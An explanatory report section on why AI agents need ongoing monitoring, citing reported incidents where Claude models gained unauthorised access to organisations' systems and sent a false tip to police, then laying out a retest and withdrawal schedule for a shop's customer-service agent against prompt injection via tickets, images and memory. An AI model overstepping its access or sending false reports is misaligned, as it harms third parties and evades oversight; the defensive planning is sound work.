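Anthropic discovered several recent incidents late. They involved its own models misbehaving, with no outside attacker, but they illustrate how failures can go undetected. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how a review of old transcripts found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. SecurityWeek reports that the review covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a separate batch. Anthropic came across that batch in August while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluator, and found a fourth incident in it, from January.

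In another case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police on 18 July. Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on 28 September, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The Associated Press' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026) reports that the police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them. If a four-week trial had begun on the day of the tip, it would have ended in August and its record would have looked clean.

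The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* reports that US officials now require AI companies to notify parties affected by such incidents. This should help those parties respond sooner, but companies can report only the incidents they have found.

Monitoring also has to continue because no finite test can bound the harm from an attacker who stays inactive until testing ends and keeps access afterwards. Singh (2026) proves this in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*.

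### A retest schedule for the shop's agent

The shop can approve a retest schedule when it approves the release. Its tests ended on 4 December 2026, and it sets the assessment to expire 90 days later, on 4 March 2027. Srivastava uses 90 days as an illustrative limit for the most serious risks and a year for the least serious. The shop chooses the shorter period because it can't retrieve leaked customer data and an expiry date partly protects against changes that nobody noticed.

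| Trigger | What the shop does | The agent in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| New model version, routing rule or default setting | Checks the lookup tool directly, runs the F-09 ticket 60 times, repeats the ordinary tasks, and has an adaptive attacker make 50 attempts in each of 40 scenarios | Stays on the old version; if the vendor has already made the change, staff approve every reply |
| Revised system prompt | Replays all saved attacks and the ordinary tasks; after ten revisions, repeats the tests for a new model | Keeps the old prompt |
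| New tool or wider permission | Checks every access limit directly and attacks each new combination of entry point and outcome | Runs without the new tool or permission |
| Changed mail filter | Replays the attacks that the old filter blocked, gives an adaptive attacker three days, and repeats the ordinary tasks | Keeps the old filter |
| Bounty report, or a published attack on a similar agent | Tries the attack and its variants within two working days | Keeps running unless the attack obtains customer data |
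| Twice as many blocked record requests as the week before | Reads the tickets behind them and adds any new attacks to the saved set | Keeps running |
| 4 March 2027 | Completes a new three-week assessment with current attack tools, including hidden text in images and instructions planted in memory | If the assessment isn't finished, the agent only drafts replies for staff to send |

The manager on duty must withdraw the agent, without waiting for anyone's approval, in any of three situations:

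- Another customer's data has reached an outsider.
- A direct check shows that the lookup tool will return the wrong customer's record. The model still follows instructions in tickets, so this tool is the main barrier against a leak.
- The tool's logs have been missing for more than a day, because the shop could no longer tell whether the barrier was working.

*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends isolating an affected agent, revoking its credentials, repairing the fault and preserving the logs. For the shop, the first two steps mean sending all tickets to staff and cancelling the lookup tool's access keys. An attacker who had copied a key could otherwise keep using it after the agent was switched off. The agent can return once the repair has passed the closure test and the person who accepted the original risk has signed a new decision.
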